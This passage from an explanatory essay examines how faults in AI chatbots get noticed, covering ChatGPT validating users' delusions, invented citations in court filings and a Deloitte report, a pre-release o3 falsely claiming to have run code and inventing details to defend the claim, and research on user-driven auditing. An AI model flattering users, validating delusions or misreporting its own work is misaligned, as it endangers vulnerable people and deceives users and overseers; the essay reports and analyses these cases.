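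The *New York Times* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In one conversation, ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Most people would have found this ridiculous if they had seen a screenshot of it.

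These cases suggest that the April backlash was a poor guide to where validation did the most harm. They don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. OpenAI's explanation of the thumbs signal concerns the April update, so it can't show that the same training caused the earlier behaviour.

### Invented cases in court filings

Invented court cases look normal, but a lawyer can expose one by looking it up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents. The list had about 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

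The people who catch AI errors in court filings are usually opposing lawyers or judges. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which the opposing lawyers, the court or both had identified suspected AI errors in a lawyer's filing. An opposing lawyer has the training to check a citation, access to the right database and a client who benefits if the citation is false. Chatbot users rarely have anyone like that checking the answers they get.

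About 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support. Larger firms may also catch more of their mistakes before filing, which would keep those mistakes off Charlotin's list.

The entries also suggest which errors people find most easily. Of the 50 most recent entries in early May 2026, 42 involved an invented source, such as a case or an exhibit, and only one involved just a misrepresentation of a real case. Misrepresentations are harder to catch, because someone has to read the case and understand it, and harder to blame on AI, because lawyers were misdescribing cases long before chatbots existed. AI tools may also misrepresent real cases less often than they invent sources.

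The person who submitted each filing missed the errors in it, and some errors also ended up in a decision by an arbitrator or judge. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having relied on invented cases. Nobody knows how many other people read these documents without noticing the errors.

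None of this proves approval gaming, because a language model can invent a plausible citation without any training on ratings, and only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the tool.

### A consultants' report and a model that claimed to run code

A similar error reached the Australian government in 2025. The consulting firm Deloitte had charged about A$440,000 for a report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients for missing their obligations. The published version cited academic works that did not exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment.

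Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report for a government department credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The reference would have looked ordinary to a reader who didn't know her work. Deloitte and the department had accepted the report before he read it, though we don't know how many people overlooked the references. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee and disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o. The cause of the invented references is also unknown in this case, so it shows who notices such errors but doesn't show that approval rewarded them.

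Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found a different kind of fabrication in April 2025, when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it repeatedly claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When testers questioned such claims, the model often invented more details to defend them.

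The testers knew which tools the model had, so they could tell that a claim was false without checking the answer. A user who wanted only the result would have had little reason to ask how the model got it. The tests took place before the public release, so they can't show how many ordinary users would have missed the problem.

This is more plausibly approval gaming than the invented citations are. Raters who can't see whether a program ran may prefer an answer that claims it did, just as the user in the CUDA example rates a silent log too highly. But training that rewards only correct final answers could also encourage a model to invent its working, and Transluce couldn't check the cause because it had no access to o3's training.

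### Users who sensed that Claude had got worse

Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of 2025 show that users can notice a decline without being able to identify its cause. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and another interfered with how the model chose its next word.

People who used Claude every day, especially for programming, could tell that it was failing at things it used to do well. They clearly remembered better answers, and faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. But the bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. In the worst hour, 16% of one model's requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request was misdirected was likely to have later ones misdirected too, so some people had repeated failures while others saw none.

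Users' complaints did not point to one cause, and Anthropic had to deny that it was deliberately lowering quality to cope with demand. The users were right that quality had declined, but engineers with access to the servers had to find out why.

Users noticed Claude's decline because they remembered a better version. Approval gaming is likely to be harder to notice this way. If a chatbot has left the same warning out of its business reviews since its release, users have no better version to compare it with.

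### What helps ordinary users find a fault

Users have also exposed faults in other kinds of algorithm after developers' tests had missed them. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected 15 examples in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only him. Other users then tried their own pictures, posted the results and argued over what they meant. Twitter said it had tested the system for bias before using it, but it had not anticipated how people would use it.

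This kind of collective testing helps a developer tell a real fault from noise. A single badly cropped photograph could be due to chance, but dozens of people trying variations can show whether there is a pattern.

The person who starts such an investigation often knows the right answer from personal experience. In one case that Shen and colleagues list, a Persian-speaking engineer saw Google Translate turn "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries. In another, a technology entrepreneur found that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Both men worked with technology, but neither needed technical knowledge to see the problem. Unlike the coffee-shop owner, both users knew something that the developer didn't.

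Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew and searched the news and social media for more. Their collection therefore contains investigations that attracted attention, and provides little evidence of how often users try and fail.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied people as they searched for faults, so they did not rely on success stories. They asked 23 people to look for harmful bias in Google's image search, then to keep a diary of similar cases they came across online over 14 days. The participants sent in 160 reports with supporting evidence. They earned $5 per report, up to $30 each, which would cover at most 138 reports, so at least 22 came from people who no longer had a financial reason to send them. What they looked for depended heavily on their own experience of bias, and discussing the cases in groups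 helped them interpret what they had found. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, they had agreed to look for bias and knew roughly what it was.

Tools can help users find more problems. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built one, described in *End-User Audits*, for investigating software that flags abusive comments. A user labels a small number of comments, and the tool predicts how she would label thousands more. It then shows her where the software's labels probably differ from hers. Using the tool, 17 people without technical training found problems that experts had already reported, as well as less familiar ones, such as the software's failure to flag veiled forms of hate.

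A tool like this applies the user's judgement, including her blind spots, to many more cases. If the coffee-shop owner approved a few business reviews that never mentioned cash, the tool would predict that she'd approve of thousands more like them. An accountant could use the same tool to find that omission across all the reviews.

Comparison tools might help people see something they had not thought of. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, developed a system for finding bias in AI-generated pictures that lets users compare the results of different prompts side by side. In a preliminary study, all 11 users said that such comparisons were helpful. One, who had asked for pictures of an African man and his car, then varied the location to test a suspicion about the objects the model added. The users had already spent 20 to 30 minutes with a simpler interface, so practice may account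 for some of what they noticed later. Forty-five people then used the full system for three weeks, and developers interviewed by Deng and colleagues found the resulting reports useful.

Pictures are easier to compare than advice because a stereotype can be visible at a glance, but a similar tool for text could show the coffee-shop owner two reviews of her plan, one addressed to her and one to a possible investor. The tool would have to ask her how the reviews differed, because asking which she preferred would only repeat the A/B test that favoured HH.

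### Cases that leave no report

The cases differ in what the person who noticed the fault had to know.

| Case | Form of fault | Who noticed | What made it noticeable | Approval gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Extreme praise and agreement | Tone specialists, then the public | Replies that were absurd to anyone | Probably |
| ChatGPT, from March 2025 | Prolonged validation of delusions | Company leaders and journalists | Claims that looked strange to an outsider | Possibly |
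| Court filings | Invented cases and quotations | Opposing lawyers and courts | A quick search, and a motive to make it | Not established |
| Deloitte report, 2025 | Invented references | An academic in the field | An unlikely book under a colleague's name | Not established |
| Pre-release o3, April 2025 | Claims to have run code | Independent researchers | Knowing that the model had no tool for it | Possibly |
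| Claude, August–September 2025 | Infrastructure bugs | Regular users | Worse results than they remembered | No |
| Twitter's image cropping | Apparent racial bias | Users who shared tests | Pictures that anyone could try | No |

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the only visible cases in court filings are those in which someone got caught and a court reported it. If a lawyer quietly withdraws a filing, there may be no court decision recording the error, and there certainly won't be one if nobody looks up an invented case.

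Comparisons between faults can be badly distorted when readers notice one fault more often than another. Suppose AI tools put 1,000 invented cases and 10,000 misrepresented rulings into court filings, and readers expose half of the inventions but only 1% of the misrepresentations. The public record would contain 500 inventions and 100 misrepresentations. Inventions would look five times as common as misrepresentations, although they were only a tenth as common.

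Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's list for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for roughly the first nine months of 2026. This trend is equally hard to interpret, because lawyers may be making more of these mistakes, or courts and opponents may be checking more often.

Having several lists helps only a little. In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 US cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797 decisions as discussing suspect citations. Researchers could use the overlap between such lists to estimate how many reported cases all of them had missed. But the estimate would still leave out false citations that no court noticed.

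None of the cases in the table is mainly about an omission, although omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice. A missing warning leaves no text for a user to screenshot or an opposing lawyer to look up.
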